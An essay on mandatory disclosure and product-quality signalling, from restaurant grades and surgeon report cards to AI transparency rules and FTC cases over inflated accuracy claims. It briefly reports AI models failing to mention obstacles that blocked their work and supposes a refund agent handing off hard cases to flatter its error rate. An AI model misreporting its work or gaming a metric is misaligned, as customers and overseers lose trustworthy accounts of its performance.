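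Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a law forcing sellers to publish whatever they know can discourage testing, because a vendor that has never tested its tool has nothing to disclose. If buyers expect sellers to obey the law, they will take silence to mean that a seller has no results rather than bad ones. A law that also requires the test avoids this problem.

Buyers may not notice that a vendor hasn't published a score. A clinic that pays $60,000 for any tool without a published score will overpay the worst vendor by $40,000. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that even published information can go unnoticed. The city already made restaurant hygiene scores public, but adding them to Yelp pages cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. A prominent warning on the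 worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%.

Sellers can also choose measures that make their products look good. An AI refund agent might get 2% of routine refunds wrong and 20% of disputed ones, and its provider could truthfully publish only the first figure. Buyers would think less of the provider for omitting the second figure only if they thought to ask for it.

Maricopa County in Arizona ran something close to a real test of unravelling. From 2011, inspectors on unannounced visits asked restaurant managers whether they wanted a letter grade. The county issued the grades for free, yet only 58% of inspections led to a published one. Among restaurants good enough for an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to have a published grade than those that only just qualified.

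### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

A law can require sellers to disclose information in a standard format, so that they can't stay silent or choose which measures to report. For years, the best evidence that this works came from restaurants. In January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Within a year, most cities in the county required restaurants to display them.

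*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. Before the grades, a restaurant's score had not affected its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Higher scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie used hospital records to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders. They concluded that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. The study was published in 2003, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades.

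In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) attributed the drop in admissions to the decline of a salmonella outbreak caused by contaminated eggs, apparently from one large ranch. The outbreak across Southern California had peaked in 1994 and 1995, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles began grading restaurants. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

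The original study could not detect this pattern because its hospital data began in 1995 and its comparison group included Northern California, which the outbreak had largely not reached. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had introduced grades in those years, and found the same apparent effect.

They also found a statistical mistake. The original model assumed that admissions for food-borne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this, Los Angeles did no better than the rest of Southern California. It still did somewhat better than California as a whole, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they counted campylobacter, a common food-borne infection that the original study left out.

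In a 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie stood by their result for Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The eggs are a simpler explanation, because Jin and Leslie's suggestion would mean that restaurants in Orange County, which had no grades, improved at least as much as those in Los Angeles.

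Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the grades may still have changed where people ate. But the value of a grade depends on the quality of the inspection. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that inspectors in New York differed too much for the grades to be reliable. In San Diego, almost every restaurant got an A.

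### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in any database.

A surgeon could exploit this by turning away sicker patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a 2% chance of dying in surgery, and the other 20 have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 15% chance without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients and the risk adjustment doesn't account for the difference, the published rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.6.

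*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) found a similar pattern in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. The study followed all heart attack patients, including those who did not have surgery, because surgeons can decline to operate but hospitals have little choice over who arrives in an emergency. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania shifted bypass surgery towards healthier patients. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before had more bypass operations but no measurable health benefit. Among those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

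The death rate among patients who had surgery fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to healthier patients, whereas earlier researchers had taken such falls as proof of better care. One benefit they found was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals. They concluded that the report cards did harm on balance, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994 and so cannot show whether hospitals improved later.

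An AI provider could improve its published error rate in the same way by having its refund agent pass every difficult case to a person. This is sensible if the airline has enough staff to handle those cases, but otherwise passengers wait for weeks while the agent's error rate falls. A published rate should therefore count every case customers bring, including the ones the agent hands over.

### Crash tests and car design

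Crash ratings are better evidence that published scores can change products. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating.

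The IIHS next ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating on both sides. Several manufacturers had strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested. In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side too, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen it.

The driver's side did get stronger, so the ratings achieved more than the surgeons' report cards did. One reason is that the IIHS ran the crashes itself, so carmakers could not choose an easier barrier. AI testers would also have to keep changing their questions so that developers could not train on them.

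### What AI providers publish

Large AI providers usually publish a system card or model card with each new model. These documents report benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities, and many now cover deception and invented answers. They can include unflattering results, such as OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. But they seldom show an airline how often a model gets an ordinary refund wrong, or how much its results vary between runs.

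The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall exaggerates how much developers cut back, because the researchers changed the questions and made several stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

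Some of the questions concern quality that buyers can't easily see. One is whether a developer discloses if it serves customers a quantized version of its model. Another is whether it reports how much its training data overlap with its capability tests, which would show how much to trust its benchmark scores. No company adequately disclosed this overlap. None of the 100 questions covers error rates in real use, so a developer could score 100 without telling buyers how often its product fails.

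The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the idea that demanding customers get more information, although three companies are too few to show it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. Unravelling would have led them to disclose more, because each company would have gained by revealing a little more than the next one.

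### Catastrophic risks and everyday errors

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure mainly about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must:

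- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks;
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved;
- report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An agent that wrongly refuses 20,000 refunds a year falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so the ban does not cover false claims about how often the agent makes that mistake.

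The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents, but much of this information goes to regulators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour such private disclosure over public information.

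The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to what buyers need. From December 2027 at the earliest, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The employer will receive these figures, but a rejected applicant may never see them. Until technical standards specify how to measure accuracy for each use, providers will have some freedom to choose a measure that makes their systems look better.

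| Source of information | Severe or catastrophic risks | Everyday error rates |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Often detailed | Benchmark scores, but seldom rates in real use |
| Transparency index | Asks whether developers publish their risk tests | No question about error rates in real use |
| California's SB 53 | Public plans and summaries | Nothing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assessments, mostly for regulators | General limitations, for companies that build on the model |
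| EU rules for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, for regulators | Accuracy figures for deployers, from December 2027 at the earliest |

Lawmakers have good reasons to address catastrophes first, since no refund could compensate for one. But a company can comply fully with SB 53 without telling its customers any more about ordinary failures than it did before.

A useful disclosure of everyday reliability would name the task and the exact version of the product, define what counts as an error, and give the number of cases and repeated runs. Most small clinics would never read it, but they could benefit from others using it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that standardised disclosures would help insurers, auditors, purchasing departments and investors to reward safer AI. If an insurer charged less to cover a reliable agent, for example, clinics could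 infer from the premiums which agents were reliable.

### Pieces and Workado

A standard format does not help if sellers make up the numbers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals had given it patient data for the product. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (hallucinations are statements that an AI system invents). In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

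Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its figures were accurate and paid no fine. It agreed that for five years it would either define any such measure in its marketing and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor check its claims. The definition matters because a company can lower its reported rate of severe errors by classifying fewer errors as severe.

No hospital could realistically have checked the figure. Confirming it would have meant reviewing roughly 300,000 summaries, which would have taken one full-time reviewer more than 12 years at five minutes each.

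Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general text, little better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained mainly on academic writing, although Workado had claimed a much wider range. A customer could have exposed the problem by testing the tool on 20 texts of known origin. A tool with 98% accuracy would almost certainly get at least 17 right, while one with 53% accuracy would have only a 0.3% chance of doing so.

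The FTC's order, which became final that August, forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers. Workado did not have to pay anything. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has broken a specific rule, but breaking the order could cost Workado more than $50,000 per violation. In another case, DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's.

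### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, the FTC turned to much larger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both, amid growing scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. The agency demanded documents from both companies two weeks later, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) in Axios.

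Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what Axios learned from a person familiar with the matter. The FTC's demands each run to more than 50 pages and cover marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify about their products.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. This would extend the approach in the Workado case from a testable accuracy figure ("98% accurate") to broader statements about safety. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is harder to prove false because any single incident is unlikely to disprove it. An inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law.

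### Why policing false claims comes first

Unravelling depends on buyers believing what sellers disclose. If the vendor of the $20,000 tool can claim without penalty that it is worth $100,000, clinics that realise this will ignore all three vendors' claims, including the two truthful ones, and go back to paying $60,000. The best vendor then has no reason to pay for a proper test, since anyone can copy its claim for free. A law that forced all three to publish a number would not help, because the worst vendor could publish a false one.

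Penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from lying. If 50 clinics believe the worst vendor, it earns an extra $80,000 from each, or $4 million a year. With a 10% chance of exposure per year, the penalty would have to be $40 million to make a year of lying unprofitable. An exposed vendor would also lose customers, which reduces the penalty needed, but $193,000 is still a small deterrent.

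Enforcement can help buyers even if it misses some false claims. In the experiment with AI lemons, accuracy labels helped people choose better systems even though a third of the lemons had misleadingly high labels. Regulators also have an advantage over buyers because US law requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC could challenge a figure of 1 in 100,000 without reviewing 300,000 patient summaries. It could ask the company for the study behind the figure and act if there wasn't one.

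If regulators punish false claims but require no disclosure, a cautious provider may publish nothing. OpenAI did not have to tell customers that its models sometimes left out obstacles, and a company that expects such an admission to trigger an investigation may not make another. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating honest reports of failures more leniently than false claims and concealment. Once regulators can punish false figures, a law requiring providers to publish specified error rates would also remove the option of staying silent.
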